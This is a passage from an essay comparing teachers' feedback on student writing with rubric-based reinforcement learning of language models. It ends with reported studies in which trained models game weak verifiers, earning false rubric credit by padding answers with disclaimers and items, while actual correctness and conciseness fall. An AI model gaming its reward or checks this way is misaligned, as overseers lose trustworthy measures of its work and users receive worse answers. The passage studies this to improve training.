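Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula gives another reason for restraint when $k$ is positive. If the cost term represents a real loss, such as damage to the policy's other abilities, the best strength in the original toy model with $\lambda = 0$ is $1 - k$. This is half the normal strength when $k$ is 0.5 and one and a half times the normal strength when $k$ is −0.5.

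Real training can also change direction as pressure increases. Shapira and colleagues show that under strong pressure, a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh the average. Suppose half of a policy's answers are plain and all score 0.6. The other half are formal, and 95% of them score 0.5 while 5% score 1, so plain answers score higher on average. If a developer generates two answers and keeps the better one, it will be plain 72.5% of the time. With a hundred answers, the best will be plain only 8% of the time, because the hundred will usually include a formal answer that scores 1. A short training run could therefore seem to support a quality that a longer run would reduce.

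### Limits, noise and critics who notice

The toy model lets voice deteriorate indefinitely, but real prose can only get so flat. Developers also limit how far the policy may move from the original. Adding this limit to the toy model shrinks both changes without altering their direction, so it reduces the harm from competition but doesn't remove it.

Noise is a bigger omission, because the toy reward contains no mistakes about the named quality. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far a developer can safely pursue a reward learned from a limited number of comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

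$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is how far the policy may move. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, moving further brings no more real improvement and risks over-optimisation. More data helps slowly. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 11%, if everything else stays the same. Limiting movement may not be enough either. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) puts it in its subtitle, can survive the usual penalty when the reward's errors are "heavy-tailed", meaning that extreme errors are relatively common.

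Critics also react to what they read. An editor who has seen the word "footfall" in ten newsletter items will probably start complaining about it, which raises $\lambda$. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can keep improving the result through this kind of correction, by regularly changing the reward to cover whatever currently matters most. Their guarantee requires that the robot waste nothing and not move too far between updates. The person must also be able to put the neglected attribute into the reward, so the method suits omitted qualities much better than tacit ones.

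### Telling the three apart

To find out which relation holds, researchers could train a policy on a named quality and have readers judge the unnamed one at several stages of training, without telling them which stage they are reading. They would also need a control run on neutral data. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained models on data designed to encourage no particular trait, and the models still changed. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, became less caring towards users. Without the control, researchers could easily mistake such a change for competition with the trait they were training.

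A run that rewards both qualities would also help, because the toy model predicts a different effect on the named quality in each case.

| Relation | Unnamed quality, compared with the control, when only the named one is rewarded | Named quality, when the reward also covers the unnamed one |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Falls | Improves less |
| Neglect | Stays about the same | Improves equally |
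| Support | Rises | Improves more |

The last column helps separate competition from a verifier that penalizes the unnamed quality. Both make that quality decline, but if the verifier's penalty is the only cause, rewarding the quality properly should not reduce completeness. Researchers could also check the verifier directly by giving it pairs of answers that differ only in voice.

Length can make two qualities appear to trade off when they don't. Tsoi and Dönmez expected qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness to improve together on a second dataset, scored by GPT-4, but every trained model got worse on the second quality. Many of the answers had become very long and repetitive. When the researchers suppressed repetition and generated new answers from the same models, both scores rose considerably. They couldn't tell whether the answers were really better or the reward model just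 gave repetitive text lower scores.

The toy model also predicts that effects between qualities are symmetric. If rewarding completeness harms voice, rewarding voice should harm completeness equally. Hunter and colleagues tested this for 24 traits, such as cooperation and power-seeking. With reinforcement learning, the effect of one trait on another correlated moderately with the reverse effect, at 0.56. When models imitated example answers, the correlation was only 0.18, perhaps because imitation also teaches whatever else is in the examples. The toy model is therefore a better guide to training with rubrics and scores than to training on rewrites.

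Across all their methods, the typical side effect on another trait was about a quarter the size of the intended effect. If the same held for qualities of writing, $k$ would typically be around 0.25 or −0.25. However, some of those side effects would have happened under neutral training too, and results for traits like power-seeking may not carry over well to the relationship between completeness and voice.

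## What teachers' comments do to students' writing

Teachers were rewarding some qualities of writing and not others long before model developers were. Researchers have counted what teachers comment on and tracked what students change in response, and a few have checked whether the qualities teachers didn't mention got worse. There is much more evidence about the comments than about their effects, and Wingard and Geosits (2014) note that studies of teachers' comments seem to outnumber studies of how the comments relate to revision.

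### Comments that would fit any essay

For *Responding to Student Writing* (1982), Nancy Sommers and two colleagues studied the comments that 35 teachers at two American universities wrote on first and second drafts. Most comments were general enough to make as much sense on a different essay. Teachers told students to be specific, to choose precise language or to think more about their audience, but rarely said where or how.

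One student argued that nuclear power is a problematic source of energy but the alternatives are worse, and also that it is quite safe and should be the main source. These arguments undermined each other. In the comments, the teacher told the student to follow the conventions of a five-paragraph essay, such as ending the introduction with a thesis sentence. Sommers thought the teacher should have pointed out the contradiction.

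The contradiction is easy to put into words, so this quality was omitted rather than tacit. But describing it takes a few sentences that fit only this essay, while a teacher has written "be specific" hundreds of times. Critics may most often name the qualities they already have a phrase for. *The Complexities of Responding to Student Writing* (Haswell, 2006) gives an example of how such phrases persist. A popular writing handbook listed 73 abbreviations for teachers to use in the margins, and its editors couldn't update the criteria because they had to keep the abbreviations the same.

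Teachers also have little time. Sommers gives the usual estimate as 20 to 40 minutes per paper. With 20 students writing eight papers each, that is 53 to 107 hours a semester for one class.

The largest count of comments is in Connors and Lunsford's *Teachers' Rhetorical Comments on Student Papers* (1993), which covers 3,000 papers marked by 300 teachers. The count included only general comments at the beginning or end of a paper and left out remarks about grammar and punctuation. According to a summary by the blogger hterry713 (2014), 11% of the responses addressed the paper's purpose and 6% addressed its audience, a category that included tone and voice. Among papers with comments, 23% had only negative ones. Connors and Lunsford blamed overwork, incomplete training and heavy curricular demands, all of which could make teachers leave out comments they could have made.

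A count like this can't establish a bias by itself. If only 6% of the papers had trouble with audience or voice, 6% would be about right. Haswell cites more direct evidence from several studies, which found that teachers often believed they were emphasising reasoning and awareness of the reader when most of their comments were complaints about surface mistakes and word choice.

Automated feedback can be even narrower than teachers' comments. Thi (2023) compared teachers' comments on essays by students in Myanmar with comments from the free version of Grammarly, a writing checker. Grammarly commented on lower-level matters such as articles and prepositions, while the teachers also commented on higher-level matters.

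Comments that look empty on paper may mean more in the classroom. "Think about your audience" could be a precise instruction to students who have just spent a week studying audience. Rutz, in *Recovering the Conversation*, agrees with Sommers's later assessment that "real" students are absent from the 1982 essay. Although Sommers's team interviewed students, the essay mostly analyses drafts and comments, without the classroom talk that surrounded them.

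### What students change

Haswell reports that when students have to revise, they carefully follow corrections to the surface of the text and disregard deeper suggestions about content and argument. They say they prefer positive comments that leave them some freedom, but they mostly make changes in response to negative comments that tell them what to do.

Students choose which comments to act on after the teacher has chosen what to mention, so their choices can add to any bias in the comments. Suppose a teacher makes eight remarks about sentences and two about the argument, and the student acts on three-quarters of the remarks about sentences and a quarter of those about the argument. On average, the student will make six changes to sentences and half a change to the argument, so a ratio of four to one in the comments becomes twelve to one in the revision.

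Sommers found that students also avoided changing anything the teacher had not commented on, even when they sensed that it needed work. Revising a paragraph was risky, and the lack of comments suggested that it was acceptable. This habit protects good qualities as well as bad ones. A student told that the Mill Street argument skips a step would probably insert a sentence and leave the plain opening alone. A language model asked to revise usually writes out the whole text again, so it can change any word. The footfall version shows how this might affect the voice.

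Some of the revised drafts in Sommers's study were worse than the originals, even though the students had done everything the teacher asked. Sommers thinks the comments drew students' attention away from what they were trying to say. In one draft about the Super Bowl, the teacher corrected the wording of individual sentences and also told the student to develop the paragraph. To develop it, the student would have had to replace many of the sentences the teacher had just corrected. Sommers doesn't report how many drafts got worse, so the study shows only that this can happen.

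Deeper comments can work when teachers put more care into them. In *A transactional view of composition instruction*, Virostek followed eight tenth-grade students and developed a commenting strategy for each. More than 70% of the comments led to revisions, and 56% had the effect the teacher intended. Questions did best, with 76% leading to revisions and 62% having the intended effect. Eight students is a small sample, and most teachers couldn't give each student so much attention. Still, a question such as "Why would closing the street bring people past the windows?" has the advantage of pointing to the missing step without supplying formal vocabulary for the student to copy.

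Sommers later reached a similar view. According to the Harvard Graduate School of Education, she found that students revise more successfully when a comment suggests a specific strategy and evokes "a network of associations" from their classes. A short comment that evokes such associations can convey more than it states, much as advice about one ordinary object might evoke a whole style of fiction in a language model.

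Students can also misread a comment completely. Haswell retells the story of a teacher who kept writing "cliché" in the margin while one student kept producing more clichés. The student thought the teacher was marking them because he liked them. The student could at least have learned from a numerical score whether the clichés were good or bad.

Some of Haswell's own methods hardly use words. In one, he puts an X beside any line that contains a surface error and leaves students to find the error themselves, which they do about two-thirds of the time. In another, he reads a paper aloud to the student, reacting as he goes and hesitating over unclear sentences. Both methods could mark the place where a tacit quality fails, because a reader can stumble over a sentence without being able to say why. The student would then have to work out what was wrong, which is much easier with a missing comma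 than with a paragraph that has no effect on the reader.

### Whether the next essay is better

A comment that improves one draft may teach the student nothing about writing the next. Even within the same paper, Bowden's *Comments on Student Papers* found no one-to-one correspondence between instructors' comments and improvements in the final version. The evidence that comments improve later papers is weaker still. Haswell found little consistent association between how much or what kind of feedback students received and how much their writing improved. In one experiment he describes, Marzano and Arthur compared comments that only marked errors, only suggested revisions or only encouraged critical thinking, and found that all three kinds had minimal effects.

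The best recent evidence comes from automated feedback. Scherer, Graham and Busse (2026), in *Can algorithm-based feedback help students to write better?*, combined 33 studies of secondary-school and university students. They measured effects with Hedges' $g$, which is roughly

$$g = \frac{M_{\text{feedback}} - M_{\text{comparison}}}{s}$$

where each $M$ is a group's average score and $s$ is the typical spread of scores within a group. Feedback improved writing overall by 0.36. If scores follow a bell curve, this means that the average student with feedback did better than about 64% of the students without it.

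| Outcome | Straight after the feedback period | At a later test |
|---|---|---|
| Surface (such as grammar and spelling) | 0.31 | −0.02 |
| Deep (such as structure, content and coherence) | 0.31 | 0.54 |

The deep outcomes rose as much as the surface outcomes did, and the gain lasted. They should have fallen if feedback generally pushed students towards correct sentences at the expense of everything else. One possible explanation is that improving one quality helps improve another, since a student who worries less about spelling may have more attention for the argument.

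However, feedback can also mention "deep" qualities. Older tools mainly corrected grammar and spelling, but newer ones also comment on structure and content, so some of the gains may be in qualities that the feedback named. Structure and coherence are also standard items on a marking scheme. If only some of the studies tested students again later, the increase from 0.31 to 0.54 could also partly reflect which studies those were. The figures give little evidence about whether students' prose kept its voice.

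Feedback from ChatGPT had no statistically significant effects, but the studies date from 2024 or earlier and current models are much stronger. A 2026 conference abstract, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of LLM-Generated Feedback on Assessed Writing Outcomes*, calls the findings for second-language learners fragmented and inconsistent. Scherer and colleagues also point out that little of what students learned transferred to new writing tasks.

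Using an automated feedback system for longer doesn't necessarily bring larger gains. ASCD's *How Effective Is AI in Giving Writing Feedback?* describes students who used one for three years. Their gains on a 900-point state test of reading and writing shrank from 9.14 points in the first year to 4.38 in the second and 1.37 in the third. The researchers suspected that students had used the system less as they moved to high school.

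### Do corrected students play safe?

The closest classroom equivalent of competition between a named and an unnamed quality comes from second-language teaching, where teachers correct students' grammar to make their writing more accurate. John Truscott's *The Case Against Grammar Correction in L2 Writing Classes* (1996) set off a long debate by arguing that teachers should stop, because correction doesn't work and does harm. According to the summary of Truscott's later papers in Valizadeh's *The Effect of Comprehensive Written Corrective Feedback* (2022), one of the harms is that students simplify their writing to stay within what they can get right.

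Some invented numbers illustrate the incentive to write simpler sentences. Suppose a student makes a mistake in 2% of simple clauses and 20% of subordinate clauses (those beginning with words like "because" or "which"). A paragraph with six simple clauses and four subordinate ones will contain 0.92 mistakes on average. If the student writes ten simple clauses instead, the average falls by 78%, to 0.2, even though the student has learned no grammar.

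Truscott cites a 1992 experiment in which Sheppard gave one group of students corrections and another comments on content. The corrected group's use of subordinate clauses fell significantly, and Sheppard thought that fear of mistakes had made the students cautious. The other group showed no significant change. But the difference between the two groups was not significant either, so the experiment doesn't establish that correction caused the fall. Valizadeh adds that the experiment had no group without feedback, and that nobody checked whether different people would code the clauses the same way.

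Two other studies that Truscott describes compared correction with comments on content. Kepner taught Spanish to two groups and found no difference in accuracy after 12 weeks, but the group that had received comments on content wrote essays with more "higher-level propositions". Semke's ten-week study of students learning German included a group that received both kinds of comment. That group did worse than students who received only comments on content, both in fluency and on a fill-in-the-blank test. Semke's comparison is better evidence about crowding out than Kepner's, because both groups received comments on content and only one also received corrections. The corrections may have distracted or discouraged the students.

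Van Beuningen, De Jong and Kuiken (2012), in *Evidence on the effectiveness of comprehensive error correction in second language writing*, tested Truscott's claims directly. Their 268 participants were multilingual pupils in the second year of Dutch secondary school. After a short biology lesson, the pupils wrote about a related topic. A week later, the researchers divided each class at random into four groups:

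- Pupils in the direct correction group received their texts back with every error corrected, and revised them.
- Pupils in the indirect correction group received codes that marked the errors, and had to correct the errors themselves.
- Pupils in the self-editing group revised their texts without any feedback.
- Pupils in the practice group wrote a new text instead.

All four groups wrote new texts one week and four weeks after that session. To see whether the corrected pupils were playing safe, the researchers calculated two measures:

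$$\text{subordination} = 100 \times \frac{\text{subordinate clauses}}{\text{all clauses}}, \qquad \text{lexical diversity} = \frac{\text{different words}}{\sqrt{\text{all words}}}$$

A pupil might write, "The heart pumps blood to the lungs, where it picks up oxygen." One of the sentence's two clauses is subordinate, so it scores 50 for subordination. Splitting the sentence into "The heart pumps blood to the lungs. It picks up oxygen there" lowers the score to 0. A 100-word text containing 60 different words scores 6 for lexical diversity.

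Both direct and indirect correction made pupils' new texts more accurate than those of pupils who had edited their own work or done extra writing. Only direct correction improved grammar, while indirect correction was most useful for other errors, such as poor word choice. Neither kind made pupils' writing measurably simpler, which is evidence against a strong trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

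The design is good, but the pupils received corrections only once. Avoidance might take longer to develop, as a student learns which constructions keep being corrected. In Mohebbi's interview *25 years on, the written error correction debate continues* (2021), Truscott argues that correction generally looks best in studies that provide it once and worst in those that repeat it over a long period. The pupils may also have had less reason than usual to fear mistakes. In a later summary, *The effectiveness of comprehensive corrective feedback in improving L2 written accuracy* (2019), the researchers say they ran the tasks themselves instead of leaving them to the usual teachers.

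In a study with more rounds of correction, Valizadeh had 90 Turkish university students write and then revise an essay each week for five weeks. One group of 30 received direct corrections, another received explanations of the grammar behind each error, and a third received comments only on content, organisation and spelling. On ten measures of sentence complexity, the group that received explanations did not differ significantly from the third group. The group that received direct corrections scored higher than the third group on three measures, including clauses per sentence. But each group was in a different class, so the results could partly reflect differences between the classes.

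Valizadeh also reviews studies by Robb and colleagues (1986), Chandler (2003) and Fazilatfar and colleagues (2014). The table puts all of these results together.

| Study | Comparison | Result for complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Robb and colleagues | Four kinds of correction | Rose in every group, with no difference between them |
| Sheppard | Correction or comments on content | Fell in the corrected group, but the groups did not differ significantly |
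| Chandler | Direct or indirect correction | No change, judged by overall ratings |
| Van Beuningen and colleagues | Two kinds of correction, self-editing or extra practice | No simplification |
| Fazilatfar and colleagues | Correction of advanced learners' writing | Rose |
| Valizadeh | Direct correction, explanations or no grammar feedback | Higher on three of ten measures with direct correction |

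These studies lend little support to the idea that correction makes students write more simply. Researchers still disagree about whether correction makes students' writing more accurate. Truscott's meta-analysis, *The effect of error correction on learners' ability to write accurately* (2007), gives a best estimate of a small negative effect on accuracy, and Truscott told Mohebbi that nothing since had changed his mind. If he is right, some of the studies may have found no loss of complexity because the corrections had hardly any effect.

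Sentence complexity is also a limited stand-in for the qualities that critics struggle to describe. A researcher can count subordinate clauses, but a higher count isn't always better. Half the clauses in the chair version of the story opening are subordinate, and none in the milk version are, counting only clauses with a complete verb. By this measure, a teacher whose comments led a student to change the milk version into the chair version would appear to have made the writing more sophisticated.

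### Criteria chosen before reading

A rubric could make up for some of what hurried teachers leave out, because someone chooses the criteria before the marking starts. Students can also find out what the teacher wants before they write. But a rubric has to leave out a great deal to be short enough for marking a stack of essays. Haswell cites a study in which Broad found writing teachers using 89 criteria to evaluate first-year students' portfolios, of which 46 concerned the text itself, 22 its context and 21 other things.

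Teachers who agree on a criterion may still disagree about what it means. In another study that Haswell cites, professors of business writing agreed that wordiness was an important fault but gave the same letter different grades, partly because they disagreed about what wordiness was. A rubric that says "avoids wordiness" can therefore leave a good deal of judgement unstated.

Fixed standards can change what teachers praise as well as how students write. Haswell writes that official tests force teachers to concentrate on a limited number of traits and leave out others they know are important. In Haswell's account, teachers who had disapproved of the five-paragraph essay ten years earlier were praising students for producing it. This is one experienced teacher's account, not a measurement.

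Students can respond quickly to a grader's stated preference. Haswell and colleagues compared students' answers in two environmental science exams. English teachers trained the students to write introductions between the exams, but the introductions got sharply worse. When the science teacher handed back the first exam, he had told the class that he took an introduction as a sign that the student didn't know the answer. That remark apparently had more effect than the English teachers' lessons.

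Students may also treat a rubric as a list of corrections to make. The University of San Diego's *Commenting on Student Writing (1)* warns about this and notes that students tend to "flatten" comments, failing to see which ones matter most. A weighted rubric at least shows which criteria matter most, whereas the teachers in Sommers's study gave commas and logic equal prominence.

Comparative judgement avoids written criteria altogether. A judge reads two whole scripts and says which is better, and software combines many such decisions into a scale. The usual model gives each script a score and assumes that the chance of script A beating script B is

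$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b)}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two scores. If judges prefer A to B three times out of four, A's score is about 1.1 higher. If they also prefer B to C three times out of four, the model predicts that A will beat C nine times out of ten. Developers commonly use the same formula to train reward models on people's preferences.

A single comparison reveals very little, so the scale becomes reliable only after many of them. In this context, reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between scripts rather than chance. For a simplified case, suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of 1, each script meets opponents of equal quality, and the opponents' scores are already known. The error variance after $n$ comparisons per script is then about $4/n$, which gives

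$$\text{reliability} \approx \frac{1}{1 + 4/n} = \frac{n}{n + 4}$$

Ten comparisons per script give a reliability of about 0.71, and 36 give 0.90. Each comparison involves two scripts, so ranking 100 scripts takes 500 comparisons to reach about 0.71 and 1,800 to reach 0.90.

A tacit quality can influence every one of those decisions, because the judges don't have to explain them. Handwriting and length can too, so high reliability shows only that the judges are responding to something in common. The ranking also doesn't tell a student why her essay came 40th out of 100, so somebody still needs to explain that to her. As with the editor's verdicts, the ranking should come first and the comments afterwards.

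### How far a student resembles a policy

Students have defences that a policy lacks. They can ask what a comment means, as the students in Sommers's study did when they told teachers they didn't understand what to change. They can also decide that the teacher is wrong. Haswell describes many reasons students resist comments, some of them poor, but he thinks one is good: students increasingly see themselves as free to use language as they wish. A student who finds "footfall" ugly can refuse to write it and accept a lower mark.

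Students also keep reading during a writing course, and a novel can teach them something about timing that no teacher has mentioned. Truscott told Mohebbi that learners need very extensive experience of good writing to get a feel for what it looks like, and that an excessive concern with errors has obscured this. A language model was trained on far more text than any student has read, but before this stage of training. During this stage, it learns only from its own outputs and the feedback on them, unless developers mix in other text.

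The biggest difference is the amount of feedback. A student in one of the classes Sommers describes might write eight papers in a semester, and the pupils in the Dutch study received corrections once. Yang and colleagues' medical model went through hundreds of training steps, each of which can include many graded answers. If losses grow with pressure, as in the toy model, a loss too small to detect after one round of correction could become obvious after hundreds.

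## What models trained on rubrics gained and lost

Hundreds of rounds of grading should make both the benefits and the losses from feedback easier to see. Researchers who trained models on rubrics reported the benefits first.

### Better than a bare score

Gunjal and colleagues trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model to answer either medical or science questions, using rewards from a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini. For comparison, they trained other copies on plain 1-to-10 ratings from the same judge, which was sometimes given a reference answer.

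The medical models were tested on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations, each with grading criteria written by physicians. The best rubric method beat the plain rating by up to 31% in relative terms. HealthBench is itself marked by rubric, so this gain might not extend to other kinds of tests. But the science models were tested on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test with known answers, and the best rubric method still beat the plain rating by up to 7%.

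In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained on part of HealthBench and tested on 1,000 other conversations:

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Plain rating | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model that saw no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model that saw a reference answer | 35.9% |

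In the rubric rows, the judge read the whole list and gave one overall rating. The model's rubrics worked about as well as the human ones, provided it had a good answer to refer to. Much of what makes a medical answer good is evidently easy to put into words, although this test could only detect qualities that physicians had already described.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used everyday requests to chatbots. A large model wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 requests and scored pairs of answers item by item. Short programs helped with items that code could check, such as whether a certain word appeared. A smaller model then learned to favour the higher-scoring answer in each pair. The researchers compared this method with several alternatives, including two reward models and the same large model scoring answers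 without a checklist.

Only the checklists improved results on all five benchmarks they tried. The table shows four of them.

| Benchmark | Before training | Same judge, no checklist | Skywork reward model | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InFoBench (requirements met) | 78.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench (all requirements met) | 71.4 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard (comparisons won) | 51.3 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 54.6 |
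| AlpacaEval (comparisons won) | 33.5 | 28.8 | 44.8 | 36.2 |

The first two benchmarks count how many stated requirements an answer meets, and checklists did best on both. In the other two, a model compares whole answers, and the reward model did better, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. Adjusting for length narrowed that margin to 41.5 against 37.1. A legibility bias would produce this pattern, but the bias would be mild, since checklists also improved the whole-answer results.

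In early experiments, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. This flaw was easy to describe once someone had noticed it, and the researchers stopped it by adding to every checklist an item that required a direct response without unnecessary material.

### Fooling the verifier

Gunjal was also one of the researchers who looked for harm from training on rubrics. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two problems that can look identical in a training score. A verifier may give credit for a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or an answer may meet the criteria it gets credit for and still be bad because the rubric leaves out something important.

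The experiment consisted of four training runs of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, two on 12,519 medical prompts and two on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric from a public collection. In each domain, one run used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Gunjal and colleagues had used GPT-4o-mini both to train and to evaluate their policies.

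A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results but never supplied rewards. The weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong verifier agreed on 92% of both. The panel members agreed with medical and science experts roughly as well as human graders typically agree with one another.

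Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured how much of the newly earned credit was false. They called this the exploitation rate:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w N J}{\sum w N}$$

The sums cover all the criteria for 300 test questions, and $w$ is a criterion's weight. $N$ is 1 if the training verifier now credits a criterion that it didn't credit 25 steps earlier, and 0 otherwise. $J$ is 1 if all three panel members say the answer fails the criterion. Suppose the verifier starts crediting three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the last two. Then the rate is (3 + 2)/(5 + 3 + 2), or 50%.

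The rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science under the weak verifier. Under the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Slower learning could explain part of the rise, because false credits make up a larger share of new credits once real improvements become rare. The rewards are clearer evidence, since the weak verifier's scores kept climbing while the panel's levelled off. The medical model's HealthBench score also peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain.

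The verifier's most common mistake, about a third of the false credits, was to give credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion. For example, if a criterion requires an answer to say that a drug causes drowsiness and to advise against driving, the verifier might give full credit for mentioning drowsiness. It also accepted claims that were only implied or merely on the right topic. The strong verifier made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but only about a seventh as often.

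As in Yang and colleagues' experiment, the criteria named what was missing, so the result isn't evidence about unnamed qualities. A better verifier helped, as expected.

### High marks for a worse answer

Even with the strong verifier, training produced a medical model whose answers judges generally preferred only when they used the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare its answers with the original model's on 500 questions. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but those without it preferred the original on 78.4%.

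The judges without the rubric also rated both models' answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

All three judges rated completeness higher and overall quality lower after training. The original model was also preferred at the end of the other runs. The science model trained with the strong verifier came closest to matching it, winning only 37.6% of comparisons on overall quality.

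Conciseness and correctness are among the easiest qualities to name, so their decline is direct evidence that training can damage qualities the rubric omits, but only indirect evidence about tacit ones. If a policy can lose brevity because little in the rubric asks for it, it could presumably lose a reassuring manner in the same way. However, nobody measured the policy's manner, and a quality that is hard to describe might depend on different parts of the model or improve along with completeness.

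The judges without the rubric still had instructions that named the five specific qualities in the table and told them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These instructions were in effect a short general rubric that favoured the original model's style.

The correctness scale depended on the number of errors, not the error rate. Under its instructions, an original answer with 2 wrong claims out of 20 should score about 5 out of 7. An answer three times as long with the same error rate would make 6 wrong claims and should score 1. The trained model's answers grew to nearly three times their original length, from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Some of the fall in correctness may therefore be due to the added length, although six false claims in a medical answer are still worse than two.

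The reversal was much weaker on HealthBench questions, where overall quality fell by only 0.24 points and relevance by 0.27. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that HealthBench's own rubrics are better balanced, but that can't explain these ratings, because the policy didn't train on those rubrics and the judges who gave the ratings never saw them. A simpler explanation is that the policy's answers to these questions grew less, to 1.7 times their original length.

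This model's score on HealthBench rose from about 0.21 to 0.32 during training, but judges without the rubric found its answers to the same questions slightly worse than before. The HealthBench gain that Gunjal and colleagues report could therefore have come with a small loss of overall quality. Their gain on multiple-choice science questions doesn't have this problem.

Each of the four settings had a single training run, so the size of any one change could be partly due to chance. The judges could also share preferences that doctors and patients don't have.

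### Asking for more

Mahmoud and colleagues think the trained model got worse because the rubrics mostly rewarded it for including things. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria from the medical rubrics. Criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight, those that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither description. Specific statements of fact alone accounted for nearly half the weight.

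During training, the weighted share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was in safety disclaimers such as advice to consult a doctor, which a model can attach to almost any answer.

The imbalance arises because someone writing a rubric can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer could mislead or waste the reader's time. A general ban such as "contains no false statements" takes only one line, but the verifier must then check every sentence. That is much harder than finding one expected fact, so accuracy can be hard to reward reliably even when the rubric names it.

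The policy also has to guess the rubric's criteria, because it never sees them and they change with every question. When the researchers showed the original medical model the criteria, the panel scored its answers 0.75 out of 1. Without seeing them, the model trained with the weak verifier never scored above 0.38. The original model could already meet most criteria when they were shown to it. A policy that isn't shown the criteria can improve its chances of meeting them by mentioning everything relevant.

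This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. When a model's answers to a question met more presence criteria, they also tended to be longer and to contain more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether training a policy on a rebalanced rubric would remove the harm.

Gunjal and colleagues had run nearly the opposite experiment, removing the "pitfall" criteria, which penalise likely mistakes. The HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect the pitfalls were poor because the model writing them had to predict mistakes it hadn't seen. HealthBench may also be unlikely to show a difference, since 76% of the weight in its own scoring rewards what a response includes.

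### Missing criteria or misleading sums

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal, this time with three training runs per setting. After the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score for what they call appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. They measured appropriateness with a separate set of HealthBench criteria on which physicians had agreed, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

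The researchers think the main problem is that the reward is a weighted sum of the criteria, so a few easy points can make up for missing the one decision that matters. They showed this by editing the original model's answers. Naming one more relevant item, without any analysis, raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

They then kept the wording of the criteria the same but changed how the verifier combined them. Appropriateness after training was 34.9 when the verifier gave credit only for complete groups of related criteria, and 36.7 when it read the whole list and gave one rating. Making the answers 42% shorter while still summing the criteria left appropriateness at 27.1, so length alone was not the cause.

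These changes recovered 32% and 38% of the lost appropriateness, so other causes could explain most of the loss. In another test, the researchers kept the ordinary sum but added one heavily weighted criterion about directness, scope and fit to the user. Appropriateness then averaged 34.2, a recovery of 29%. Adding a criterion for an omitted quality therefore helped nearly as much as changing the arithmetic, which is consistent with both Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation and the new one.

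The harm also varied by subject. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The rise in writing counts against the expectation that legibility bias is worst in creative work. The researchers can't explain it, though they suggest that a policy trained on writing may work new material into the text instead of tacking it on.

### When people read the results

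Two models judging without a rubric preferred the trained policy's writing to the original's in more than 98% of comparisons, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts. But on science answers, one of them almost always preferred the trained policy, while the other preferred the original 90% of the time. Because the model judges disagreed so much on the science answers, human evaluation is worth paying for.

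Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write short stories, using a frozen copy of the original model as the judge. The judge compared pairs of stories on one criterion at a time. Every 100 steps, the researchers added a new criterion, which then carried half the weight. Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time.

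That is the best human evidence so far that training on written criteria can improve fiction, but the rubric kept changing. With a fixed rubric like Gunjal and colleagues', the reward rose steadily, but the stories stopped improving after a few hundred steps. According to a model judge, the fixed rubric's stories beat the original's 57.5% of the time, compared with 73.9% for the changing rubric's. Comparing two whole stories on a single criterion may also let other qualities influence the choice. An editor asked which of two openings has the stronger imagery might well pick the one that is better overall.

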